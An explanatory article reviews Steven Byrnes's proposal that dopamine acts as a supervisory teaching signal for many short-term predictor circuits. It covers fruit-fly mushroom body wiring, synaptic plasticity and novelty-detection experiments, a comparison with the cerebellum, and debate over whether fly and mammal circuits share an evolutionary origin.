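# Steven Byrnes on fruit-fly mushroom bodies and dopamine-supervised learning

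## Byrnes's claim that dopamine can teach predictions

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release onto others. It can change how strongly neurons connect, so it could act as a teaching signal. Since the 1990s, the leading account has been that it teaches about reward, rising when things go better than the animal expected and falling when they go worse. Steven Byrnes accepts that account but thinks dopamine has a second job. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 10 August, Byrnes (2021) argued that in some parts of the brain dopamine carries a much more specific correction, indicating what a circuit should have put out a moment earlier. His clearest evidence came from the fruit fly.

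Byrnes came to neuroscience from physics. He has a physics doctorate from UC Berkeley and, according to Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*, worked as a physicist in academia and industry. He now describes himself as a researcher in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a particular focus on brain algorithms. AGI is a hypothetical AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence.

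Byrnes first made his argument for mammals and added the fly evidence later. In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (October 2020), he pointed out that a brain can sometimes work out after the event what it should have done. He called this "shoulda" information, as in "you shoulda blinked". In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (June 2021), he proposed that dopamine carries it. He added a warning to that post in January 2023 that it has important errors, mostly about anatomy, though he still mostly stands by its reasons why such signals would be useful. He admitted that the case for mammals was indirect. Then his friend Adam Marblestone, who had co-written a 2016 paper on how different brain areas might learn from different training signals, sent him the fly work, which Byrnes called "crystal-clear evidence". He also wrote that he is very far from a fly expert. Nearly everything he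 knew about flies came from a 2018 talk by the neuroscientist Larry Abbott and a 2020 paper by Li and colleagues on the wiring of the fly's mushroom body, the structure where it links smells to good or bad outcomes.

Byrnes revised the post in December 2024 but kept its thesis. In the 2021 version, he proposed "dozens-to-hundreds" of these circuits in the mammal brain and placed them in the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex. In the revision, he proposes "many" and places them mainly in the striatum and neighbouring regions. He is also less hesitant about the idea that the fly and mammal circuits share a common evolutionary origin. He added a passage on the "critic" in reinforcement learning that connects dopamine's proposed second role to its accepted first one.

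### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The evidence for dopamine's accepted job goes back to Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys. In one task, a monkey earned a drop of fruit juice by touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of practice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

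Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this pattern to a quantity in temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. The algorithm keeps an estimate V of all the reward still to come, and at each time step it computes an error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the animal got, plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before.

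An example with invented numbers shows why this fits the monkey results. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is a burst. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 1 before any reward arrives, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, also a burst. When the expected juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so there is no burst or dip. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is the dip.

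The same idea explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light means food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the food is no longer a surprise. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount how Steinberg and colleagues made the blocked learning happen in 2013 by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons. This is evidence that dopamine causes learning rather than just accompanying it.

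Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic result among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also say that researchers openly dispute what it means. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in the original monkey experiments responded in the textbook way. Later work found that dopamine neurons differ in their genes and activity depending on where they send their signals, and that the activity of many of them doesn't look like reward prediction errors. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine release in rats that tracked errors in predicting cues with no value to the animal. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) argues for a dopamine signal about actions. Both results differ from Byrnes's hypothesis, but they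 weaken what would once have been the obvious objection to it, that dopamine signals only reward.

### A grade or the right answer

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided only by a signal of how well things went. Supervised learning uses a signal of what the output should have been. Byrnes's June 2021 post illustrates the difference with a marked exam. A teacher who writes only "B+" at the top gives the pupil a reward signal, and the pupil has to guess which answers lost marks, try different ones and sit another exam. A teacher who writes that the answer to question 72 was D, not B, gives a supervisory signal, so the pupil knows exactly what to change.

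So supervised learning is faster, but it only works when something can supply the right answer, and often nothing can. An animal that goes out in the rain and has a miserable day doesn't learn which of the countless other plans would have been better. The right answer is easier to supply for bodily reactions such as salivating or flinching. The animal can only do more or less of each, and the right amount usually becomes clear within a second or so.

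Byrnes works through the example of salivation in both versions of the post. A small circuit has an output line running down to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and activity on that line is a signal to salivate. Suppose a person who has not been salivating gets a mouthful of salt. The taste buds connect directly to the brainstem, which therefore has the information that the person should be salivating and should have started a little earlier. Dopamine neurons carry this information back up to the circuit. The circuit then strengthens its response to whatever was happening just before the salt arrived (perhaps the sight of a salt shaker tipping), so next time it sends the signal in advance.

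That dopamine signal does not indicate whether salt is good or bad. Byrnes separates it from reward more clearly in a variant where someone who badly needs salt bites into a peanut they thought was unsalted and finds it very salty. The circuits that chose the peanut should get a burst of reward dopamine because the choice turned out well. The salivation circuit should get a correction because it did not call for saliva. A single dopamine signal broadcast everywhere could not do both.

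Byrnes therefore proposes many small circuits that all run the same learning algorithm, each with its own output and its own dopamine signal, so 47 outputs would need 47 signals. When a commenter asked whether dopamine might also supervise the brain's predictions of what it is about to see or hear, Byrnes was reluctant to agree, because those predictions are made in terms of learned concepts. An animal has a great many of these and keeps adding more as it learns, whereas the number of dopamine signals seems to be fixed.

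Throughout his work on the brain, Byrnes separates the learning circuits from their teachers. His Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, initially produces outputs that are no use to the animal, and becomes useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime. His Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is innately wired and sends the rewards and supervisory signals. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, describes this as evolution building a teacher and a learner into the same brain.

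### The critic is already a supervised learner

The December 2024 revision explains why the contrast between dopamine's two jobs is less sharp than it first looks. Many reinforcement learning systems have an "actor", which chooses what to do, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor must choose among a vast number of possible actions without being told the right one. The critic's problem is much easier. It outputs a single number, and a moment later the system can compute what that number should have been, so the critic's learning is supervised.

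In the model of Schultz and colleagues, the critic's estimate V is a weighted sum of signals about the cues present, and each weight changes in proportion to its cue's activity multiplied by δ. If δ is read as "target minus output", with r(t) + γV(t+1) as the target and V(t) as the output, this is an ordinary rule for correcting a predictor. The 1997 paper calls dopamine a "supervisory signal" for changes in synaptic weights. The target includes the critic's own next estimate, so it is partly a guess, at least until the reward arrives.

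The standard view, when it includes a critic, thus already includes one dopamine-supervised circuit. Byrnes claims that there are many more, and that most of them predict something other than value. The monkey recordings can't settle whether he is right, since both views expect the neurons that serve the critic to match reward prediction error well. Evidence for his claim has to come from separate dopamine signals that carry different content and reach circuits with different outputs.

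### The short-term predictor

Byrnes's name for the repeated circuit is the short-term predictor. It has three kinds of connection. Context lines bring in information about what is going on, the more varied the better, and most of it can be irrelevant. The output is the line that the circuit learns to activate. The supervisor is the line that brings the correction, and in dopamine-supervised learning dopamine neurons play this part. (In the fly, Kenyon cells supply the context and mushroom body output neurons the output.)

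Byrnes leaves open whether the supervisory signal carries the ground truth (that saliva was due) or the error (that there was too little saliva). A recording would show the difference. A ground-truth signal would appear every time salt hit the tongue, however well the circuit had prepared for it, while an error signal would fade as the circuit learned, much as the dopamine burst in response to juice faded in Schultz's monkeys.

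Byrnes offers a toy rule to show that neurons could do this job. Suppose the output should fire 0.5 seconds before the supervisor. For each context line, the rule divides how often the line fires 0.5 seconds before the supervisor by how often it fires in general. If the ratio is high, the rule strengthens the connection from that line to the output.

Here is the rule at work on invented numbers. Over 1,000 time windows, the supervisor fires 20 times.

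| Context line | Fires 0.5 seconds before the supervisor | Fires in general | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 times (80%) | 40 of 1,000 windows (4%) | 20 |
| B | 10 of 20 times (50%) | 500 of 1,000 windows (50%) | 1 |

Only A gets a stronger connection. B fires before half of the events, but it also fires half the time overall. The supervisor follows 16 of A's 40 firings, or 40%, compared with a background rate of 2%. It follows 10 of B's 500 firings, which is exactly the background rate. If the output fired whenever A did, 24 of its 40 firings would be false alarms and it would miss 4 of the 20 events, but these errors do little harm when the output is salivation.

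A real circuit would need something better than this ratio, because a single coincidence can produce a high score. A line that fired only once in the 1,000 windows, just before the supervisor, would score 5% against 0.1%, a ratio of 50, and beat A. The rule also scores each line separately, so in the blocking experiment it would strengthen the sound along with the light, and rats don't learn that way. A supervisor that carries the error would do better there, since once the light alone produces the right output, no error remains to drive learning about the sound. Byrnes acknowledges that this is a toy model. He uses it to show that the basic job is easy and leaves the actual learning rule to experiment.

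### Why predict a signal the brain already has

Byrnes's 2020 post argues that a learned predictor is useful, even though the brainstem could trigger salivation itself once it works out that saliva is due, because the supervisory signal comes too late. Flinching does no good after a ball has hit you in the face. You need to flinch half a second earlier, when you hear "Watch out!" or see a child raising a toy gun, and evolution could not have wired in those particular cues. A predictor can learn them from experience and trigger the response earlier. Byrnes at first thought timing was the only good reason to build such a circuit. He has since added others, including data compression and novelty detection, but the 2021 post still treats timing as the main one.

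In 2020, while explaining why he disliked the usual talk of "predictions" and "errors", Byrnes noted a puzzle about flinching and ducking. If someone hears a shout and ducks, and the ball sails past, the prediction of a blow was in one sense false, yet ducking was right. A supervisor that fired only on impact would send no signal after a successful duck, and over many such ducks it could train the habit away. The brainstem would need some other sign that the danger had been real, such as the sight of the ball going by. Salivation doesn't have this problem, because the salt reaches the tongue whether or not saliva is already there.

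## How the fruit fly's mushroom body learns from dopamine

The mushroom body has one half on each side of the fly's brain. It has all three parts of Byrnes's short-term predictor, and it is small enough that anatomists have traced its wiring synapse by synapse.

### From a smell to an action

Odour signals start in receptor neurons. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that most of these neurons make only one type of odour receptor, and that all the neurons with the same type connect to the same one of 51 small knots of tissue (glomeruli). Projection neurons carry the signals from the glomeruli to the mushroom body and to another region, the lateral horn. In the mushroom body, the projection neurons connect to Kenyon cells, which connect to the output neurons.

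The slides of Larry Abbott's lecture, on MIT OpenCourseWare, give rough sizes for each stage:

| Stage | Neurons | Types | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor neurons | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Projection neurons | 200 | 50 | 35 |
| Kenyon cells | 2,000 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Output neurons | 34 | 21 | 20 |

"Dimensions" means roughly the number of independent ways a stage's activity can vary. The jump from about 35 dimensions to about 1,000 is the pattern separation step. Each Kenyon cell gets input from a largely random mix of about six or seven projection neurons and fires only when several of them are active together. Inhibition across the whole population keeps most Kenyon cells silent, so any one odour activates only a small percentage.

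Suppose one odour activates channels A, B and C, and another activates B, C and D. If the channels connected straight to an output neuron, weakening the response to the first odour would also weaken two of the three inputs for the second. But a Kenyon cell that needs A, B and C together fires only for the first odour, so the fly can change that cell's synapse without affecting the response to the second.

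The output neurons then bias the fly towards approach or avoidance. In a 2013 experiment shown in Abbott's slides, Moshe Parnas and colleagues tested how much of the fly's behaviour depends on this path. They used one minute of electric shocks to train flies to avoid one of two odours, waited 15 minutes, and then blocked the Kenyon cells' output by warming the flies to 32°C. The trained flies went back to choosing like untrained ones, whose choices were unaffected by the same block. So flies can react to odours without the mushroom body, but they need it to use what they have learned about those odours.

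### Shared context, separate teachers

*The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) maps the wiring in detail, using electron microscope images of the brain of one adult female fruit fly (Drosophila). It reports 1,927 Kenyon cells on the right side of the brain. Their long fibres run in parallel through 15 compartments, and in each compartment they meet particular dopamine neurons and particular output neurons. The same odour signal therefore passes through all the compartments, and the fly could learn something different about it in each one.

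This layout matches Byrnes's hypothesis of shared context lines and a separate supervisor for each output, although the pairing is only approximate. One cluster of dopamine neurons, PPL1, has six types, each with one cell per side. The other main cluster, PAM, has 15 types with 3 to 26 cells each, and each cell covers only part of its compartment. The output neurons also differ widely in how much context they get, with one connecting with 122 Kenyon cells and another with 1,694.

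PPL1 neurons generally convey punishment and PAM neurons generally convey reward, which seems more like two reward signals than a set of specific corrections. But the signals divide further. In an experiment by Nobuhiro Yamagata and colleagues, which also appears on the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, hungry flies learned to link an odour with sugar. One type of PAM neuron, PAM-α1, mattered for food value rather than taste. Blocking it did not significantly affect the immediate memory that flies formed with arabinose, which is sweet but not nutritious, but it did impair the 24-hour memory that they formed when the experimenters added nutritious sorbitol. Different dopamine neurons therefore send different reward signals to different compartments, though both kinds of signal are still about value.

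The context also includes more than smell. Li and colleagues found that about 8% of Kenyon cells get mostly visual input. Others get information about temperature and humidity, and the team identified a likely route for taste. These inputs stay partly separate through to the output neurons, some of which get their input mainly from visual Kenyon cells. Byrnes suggests that evolution could make use of this separation, for example with one predictor trained on smell and another on vision, where one can veto the other, though he says he made that example up.

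Li and colleagues also described 14 types of "atypical" output neurons (12 of them new), which collect input from outside the mushroom body's lobes as well as from Kenyon cells. Byrnes treats the extra inputs as more context. At least five of these types connect strongly and directly to neurons that descend from the brain to drive movement, so what the mushroom body learns can reach the fly's muscles in very few steps. The team also found that many output neurons connect back to the dopamine neurons, both within and between compartments. A fly could use those connections to compare what it predicted with what happened.

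### How dopamine changes a synapse

Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, were the first to demonstrate a long-term change at the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. They presented an odour while artificially activating particular dopamine neurons. The flies learned about the odour, and the output neuron's response to it became weaker. The order of the odour and the dopamine neuron activation mattered, and dopamine acted only within its own compartment. How far the learning spread to another odour depended on how many Kenyon cells the two odours shared, as the A-B-C example would suggest.

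Dopamine can teach the fly by weakening the output because of what the output neurons do. Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) found in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* that activating an output neuron generally had the opposite effect on behaviour from the memory that dopamine wrote in its compartment. For example, flies were attracted when the experimenters switched on the output neuron of the compartment γ1pedc, while dopamine there produced an aversive memory. When a shock follows a smell, dopamine weakens that smell's drive to "approach", and the fly's behaviour shifts towards avoidance. In the fly, dopamine mostly corrects output neurons for having just fired when they should not have. In Byrnes's salivation example, dopamine instead strengthened the right response, but his hypothesis allows for either sign.

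Glenn Turner, the senior member of Hige's team, said in Medical Xpress' *First direct evidence for synaptic plasticity in fruit fly brain* (2015) that he planned to use genetic tools to find the molecules involved. Annie Handler, working in Vanessa Ruta's laboratory at Rockefeller University, later traced the effect of timing to two dopamine receptors. In *Dopamine and the Temporal Dependence of Learning and Memory* (2019), Handler reports that a synapse weakens when the odour comes before the dopamine and strengthens when the dopamine comes first. Flies missing either receptor could change their synapses in only one direction.

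The flies' behaviour followed the same pattern. An odour that came before a punishment became aversive, and one that came after it became attractive, presumably because it signalled that the punishment was over. Flies could form and reverse these associations from one trial to the next. Byrnes's toy rule uses only cues that come before the supervisory signal, whereas the fly's rule also uses cues that come after it, with the opposite effect.

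Even this account is probably too simple for single synapses. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* examined calcium signals, which help control transmitter release, at the Kenyon cells' individual contact points. After dopamine-induced learning, some signals grew and others shrank, even along the same fibre, depending on how large they had been initially. The output neuron adds up input from a great many contact points, so its overall response can still fall reliably.

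### The resemblance to the cerebellum

Byrnes introduces the fly circuit by way of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the vertebrate brain that helps to control movement. Li and colleagues call the likeness striking, and Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues (2025), in *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures*, match the two part by part:

| Role | Mushroom body | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
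| Input | Projection neurons | Mossy fibres |
| Pattern separation | Kenyon cells | Granule cells |
| Keeping activity sparse | One large inhibitory neuron (APL) | Golgi cells |
| Learned output | Output neurons | Purkinje cells |
| Teaching signal | Dopamine neurons | Climbing fibres |

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum learns patterns in the signals that other parts of the brain send, and sends those signals itself a little earlier. He proposes the same purpose for the mushroom body. The two circuits' shared layout makes this plausible, but it can't show that they use their teaching signals in the same way.

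Some differences between the cerebellum and the mushroom body are small, such as a granule cell having about four inputs and a Kenyon cell about seven. Others matter more for the analogy. The cerebellum's teaching signal doesn't use dopamine, so the cerebellum supports Byrnes's idea of a supervised circuit but not his idea about dopamine. Its Purkinje cells also send their output on for further processing, whereas some of the fly's output neurons connect directly to neurons that drive movement.

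Rudelt and colleagues also question the standard assumption that, in both structures, the pattern separation layer stays fixed and all the learning happens at its output. In flies and honeybees, a few pairings of an odour with sugar increase the Kenyon cells' responses to that odour within 5 to 15 minutes. Longer training in flies increases the number of Kenyon cells that respond. The timing window for changes at the synapses coming into this layer runs from at least 40 milliseconds before to 100 milliseconds after in the fly, compared with about 25 milliseconds either way in the cerebellum. Byrnes's predictor could cope with context lines that change, but some of the fly's learning would then happen before the signal reaches the synapses he has in mind.

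### Does dopamine carry the target or the error?

Suppose a Kenyon cell has activity x, the output neuron has activity y, and the output should have been t. A standard rule for supervised learning changes the synapse by

r·x·(t − y)

where r is the learning rate. The subtraction could happen in the synapse, in which case dopamine carries the target t (the ground truth). Or it could happen upstream, in which case dopamine carries the error t − y. The synapse ends up the same either way, but only an error signal fades as the circuit learns. Here is what happens if x and t are both 1, r is 0.5 and the output starts at 0:

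| Trial | Output | Dopamine if it carries the target | Dopamine if it carries the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

Byrnes thinks the choice makes no difference to his broader argument, but the fly evidence does narrow the options.

For the synapse to do the subtraction, its change has to depend on the output neuron's activity. In the fly it apparently doesn't. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, note that the change depends on when the Kenyon cell and the dopamine neuron fire, but apparently not on how fast the output neuron fires. They write the rule as

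dw/dt = D·k − K·d

Here w sets the strength of the synapse, k and d are the current activity of the Kenyon cell and the dopamine neuron, and K and D are fading traces of their recent activity. The equation doesn't include the output y. If the odour comes first, K is still high when the dopamine neuron fires, so K·d is large and the synapse weakens. If dopamine comes first, D·k is large and the synapse strengthens.

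So either the subtraction happens upstream, or the fly doesn't subtract at all and dopamine just signals the event. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar ran simulations that suggest when this difference would matter. They built networks of 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons, and optimised the fixed connections as a stand-in for evolution and development. The networks then learned new odours using only the dopamine rule. Networks without feedback could learn that an odour predicts a reward or punishment, but only networks with feedback managed extinction, where the animal has to unlearn an association because the expected outcome stops coming, and second-order conditioning, where a new odour gains value from one the animal already knows.

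When an expected shock doesn't come, there is no event to detect, so only a signal that takes the prediction into account can mark the shock's absence. Networks without feedback did badly even at simple conditioning when the researchers optimised them for all the tasks together, with an error rate of 0.42 compared with 0.0 for networks with feedback.

The successful networks developed something like prediction errors, even though nobody had built them in. The activity of some model dopamine neurons dropped below baseline when an expected outcome didn't arrive. Others fired both when one kind of outcome arrived and when the opposite kind was missing. The reward prediction error was clearest across the whole population, and performance got worse when the researchers allowed fewer compartments. These simulations show what would work rather than what flies do, but recordings have also found activity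 related to reward prediction in real mushroom body dopamine neurons.

Other evidence is less clear. *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* describes the PPL1 neurons as encoding negative prediction errors when a punishment arrives. But the first shock would cause the same burst if dopamine carried the target instead of the error, so only recordings from trained flies could distinguish them. *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons* reports that Kenyon cells connect back onto dopamine neurons in a positive feedback loop that learning requires. Subtracting the prediction would require it to reduce dopamine, but a positive loop would increase dopamine. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar found that adding such connections to their model did not change its main results.

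Dopamine seems more likely to carry an error signal than a pure target, at least where flies have to unlearn something. Each compartment gets its own dopamine, as Byrnes's account requires, but the error probably isn't separate for each output, because the information that makes it up seems to come from many compartments at once.

### The novelty detector

The clearest case of a fly dopamine signal that isn't about reward or punishment comes from the compartment α′3, which Daisuke Hattori, Richard Axel and colleagues studied. In their recordings, shown in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, the output neuron's response to repeated pulses of one odour shrank over the first nine pulses, but the neuron still responded to a different odour. The response to the first odour was still weak after 30 pulses and a gap of about three minutes, during which the flies smelled another odour.

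Hattori and colleagues reported in 2017 that this fading requires the compartment's dopamine neuron to respond to the odour. Switching on the output neurons made flies behave as if alerted, and silencing those neurons removed the alerting response to new odours. So the compartment appears to signal that an odour is new, and dopamine trains it to stop signalling this.

Byrnes points out that a very simple circuit would do this. The output neuron would connect directly to the dopamine neuron, and dopamine would weaken whichever synapses had just been active. Every response would then reduce the next one. In the notation above, this is supervised learning with a target of zero, since r·x·(0 − y) is negative whenever the output is active. With x = 1 and r = 0.5, the response would go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The circuit would also need some slow process to restore the synapses, or it would eventually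 stop responding to anything.

That wiring is a thought experiment. The output would also fade if the dopamine neuron responded equally to every odour, familiar or not, so the result doesn't settle whether dopamine carries the target or the error. The case also differs from Byrnes's main examples because the dopamine arrives with the odour itself, so the output isn't learning to anticipate anything. But the result does show that a dopamine neuron can train an output with no obvious connection to value, a part of Byrnes's claim that the reward and punishment compartments can't support on their own.

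### Dopamine also acts in the moment

Dopamine also controls whether a fly uses a memory it already has, as Michael Krashes and colleagues showed in 2009. Flies that have learned to link an odour with sugar normally follow the odour only when they are hungry. The researchers found dopamine neurons that are active in fed flies and quiet in hungry ones. Turning these neurons on after training made hungry flies stop following the odour, and turning them off made fed flies start.

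Raphael Cohn, Ianessa Morantte and Vanessa Ruta found a similar effect in single neurons in 2015. They stimulated the Kenyon cells directly and measured the response of an output neuron in the γ4 compartment before and after activating a group of dopamine neurons. The response changed markedly in 10 preparations, while 6 controls showed no significant change. Byrnes reads both experiments as dopamine gating the predictor's output, and he presumes the same signals also gate its learning. But gating and learning aren't always clearly distinct. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar cite evidence that dopamine strengthens some of these synapses when the Kenyon cells are silent, and they model this as a kind of learning that erases old memories. In their simulations, it kept synapses usable after thousands of trials. Without it, the strength of most synapses ended up close to zero.

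Cohn and colleagues also found that dopamine activity changes with the fly's movements. In 12 recordings from 6 flies, activity was higher in the compartments γ2 and γ3 and lower in γ4 and γ5 during bouts of flailing. Sugar and electric shock also affected these dopamine neurons. The link to movement is a problem for the idea that dopamine here is purely a teaching signal for reward and punishment. If dopamine changes synapses whenever it coincides with an odour, a fly that struggles while smelling something harmless could learn something false about it.

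One answer is that the movement signal is itself worth predicting. When Jiang and Litwin-Kumar had their networks track changes between three internal states, odours that had preceded the same change later produced similar patterns in the output neurons. A downstream circuit could use those patterns to prepare for the change. That would fit Byrnes's view, since dopamine would be supervising a prediction about the body rather than about reward.

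It is less clear whether flies need dopamine to drive learning while they move. In a simulated search for a food odour, blocking dopamine-driven learning during the search left networks further from the source. But networks optimised from the start without learning during the search did about as well as networks that used it. The same model dopamine neurons often carried both movement and reward signals, as they do in real flies, so a compartment's dopamine can't always be a correction for just one output.

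## Whether mammals have the same arrangement

Whether dopamine in mammals trains separate predictors is a different question from whether the fly's mushroom body and some part of the mammal brain descend from the same circuit in a common ancestor. Dopamine's role could have changed in either lineage since that ancestor lived, 600 to 700 million years ago by Byrnes's estimate. The same arrangement could also have evolved twice without a shared origin, as he thinks happened with the mushroom body and the cerebellum.

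### The worm evidence for a common origin

Two structures are homologous if they inherited their similarity from a common ancestor. The main evidence that the mushroom body is homologous to part of the mammal brain comes from a marine worm, the ragworm Platynereis dumerilii. In 2010, Raju Tomer and colleagues compared its mushroom bodies with the vertebrate pallium, the region that gave rise to the cortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala.

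Their abstract, reproduced in NeuWrite West's *Stanford Journal Club*, describes a detailed map of gene activity in the worm's developing brain. Cells in different places switch on different combinations of genes, so researchers can use the combinations as coordinates to compare species. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* gives some of the matches. The gene FoxG1 is active towards the front of the vertebrate forebrain and at the tip of the worm's brain. Wnt5/8 is active in both the pallium and the worm's mushroom bodies, and in both animals its activity flanks that of another gene, Hh, nearer the midline.

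Tomer and colleagues concluded that the two structures develop from similar positions through shared mechanisms, and that they contain types of neuron the common ancestor already had. They called this "deep homology", meaning that structures which may now look very different share an inherited genetic programme. *Brainy worms evolution of the cerebral cortex*, an account from the team's own institute, EMBL, describes the likely ancestral structure as a dense group of cells that processed smells and directly controlled movement. *Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* later reported that cells in the worm's mushroom bodies respond to several chemicals, which fits the part about smell.

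This evidence concerns where the tissue develops, which cells it contains and what those cells respond to. It would support a common origin for the mushroom body and the pallium, but it doesn't show that their shared ancestor used dopamine to correct predictions.

### A paper about a different part of the fly brain

Byrnes also relied on a second paper, which he seems to have misread. In an update to the 2021 version of *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, he wrote that he had skimmed both papers and thought the second one matched the mushroom body to the mammalian amygdala and hippocampus. But *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (Strausfeld and Hirth, 2013) is mainly about the central complex, linked structures along the midline of the insect brain that help select and maintain actions. The abstract doesn't mention the mushroom body,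 and neither does King's College London's press release about the paper, *'Strikingly similar' brains of man and fly may aid mental health research*.

The same two researchers co-wrote a follow-up that makes the distinction clearer. In *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015) again compare the central complex with the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. They mention the mushroom bodies as a learning and memory region that passes information to the central complex indirectly.

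In 2021, Byrnes thought the best match for the mushroom body lay somewhere between the two papers' proposals, in a part of the cortex that he thought included the amygdala, hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex. Because the two proposals were close, he thought the resemblance was probably not a coincidence. Without Strausfeld and Hirth, only the worm study directly supports a common origin for the mushroom body.

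The problem got worse when Byrnes moved his mammal circuits to the striatum. If both papers are right, the mushroom body corresponds to the pallium and the central complex to the striatum. The fly circuit he finds so convincing would then have a different ancestor from the mammal circuit he compares it to. Fiore and colleagues also describe dopamine as playing its accepted role in both the central complex and the basal ganglia, where bursts make the actions that led to them more likely in future. In his December 2024 revision, Byrnes still cites both papers, but calls them only "vaguely compatible" with his comparison and says he isn't too concerned about the details.

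### The case for convergence

Even the worm study has a gap, because its argument depends on worms and flies having inherited their mushroom bodies from a common ancestor. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* notes that some major groups of segmented worms have nothing comparable. That suggests mushroom bodies arose within the segmented worms, after they split from the insects' ancestors. The paper calls homology claims based on only two distantly related groups "highly tentative" at best. Researchers who favour an older origin point to similar structures in flatworms, ribbon worms and velvet worms, which could all have inherited them.

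A second objection comes from vertebrate evolution. *Five Breakthroughs* reports a general consensus that the pallium and basal ganglia emerged with the first vertebrates. Amphioxus, a small fish-like animal, is much more closely related to us than any insect is, yet its brain seems to have counterparts only of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Either its ancestors lost the pallium or the pallium evolved later, in vertebrates. This doesn't rule out Tomer's proposal, since a patch of smell-processing cells could be older than anything an anatomist would call a pallium. But it makes the ancestor less likely to have had the whole circuit, with separate outputs and matching teaching signals.

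Newer genetic evidence favours a single origin for brains in general. *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* bases its case on DNA that controls genes in the midbrain, so it offers little evidence on whether the mushroom body and the cortex share an ancestor. *Circadian Clock Dysfunction and Psychiatric Disease* cites Farris's argument that the mushroom body is instead homologous to the cerebellum. Byrnes attributes that resemblance to convergent evolution.

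Convergent evolution would still be of some use to Byrnes. *Decision-making and action selection in insects*, which compares the vertebrate basal ganglia with the insect pathway for learning about smells, suggests that features found in both might reflect general principles of decision-making. If predictors trained by dopamine evolved twice, that would suggest the design is a good one. But someone would first have to show that mammals have them, which fly research can't do.

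Byrnes's confidence has gone up and down. In 2021 he first wrote that he didn't know whether the circuits were homologous and that the likeness could be a coincidence, then added that he had "somewhat higher confidence" after looking at the two papers. In the December 2024 revision he wrote only "It's possible!" He made a stronger claim in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AGI (a hypothetical AI that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain), writing that "There seems to be a homology" between the mushroom body and the human cortex. A footnote to that sentence is more cautious, beginning "If my suggestion is right". The post was last revised in January 2026, but its changelog doesn't list the sentence among the 2026 changes, so it may be older than the December 2024 wording.

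If Tomer is right, the cortex is the mammalian match for the mushroom body. But in that post, Byrnes argues that both structures learn from scratch, which is a broader claim than that dopamine supervises their learning.

### Where the mammal circuits would be

Byrnes placed these predictors in the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex in 2021 and in the striatum in December 2024, but the two versions overlap. The 2021 version already included the ventral striatum, and the revision's "extended striatum" includes part of the amygdala as well as the caudate, putamen and nucleus accumbens. Anatomists already class some of the amygdala as striatum-like. The revision dropped the prefrontal cortex, although Byrnes still thinks that some parts of the cortex work partly like these predictors.

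In a comment on his June 2021 post, Byrnes wrote that practically everything it said about anatomy was "at least partly wrong and sometimes very wrong". In the changelog of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, revised in July 2024, he wrote that he was "just really confused about lots of things in 2022". His case for such circuits never depended on their location, so the anatomy gave it little support.

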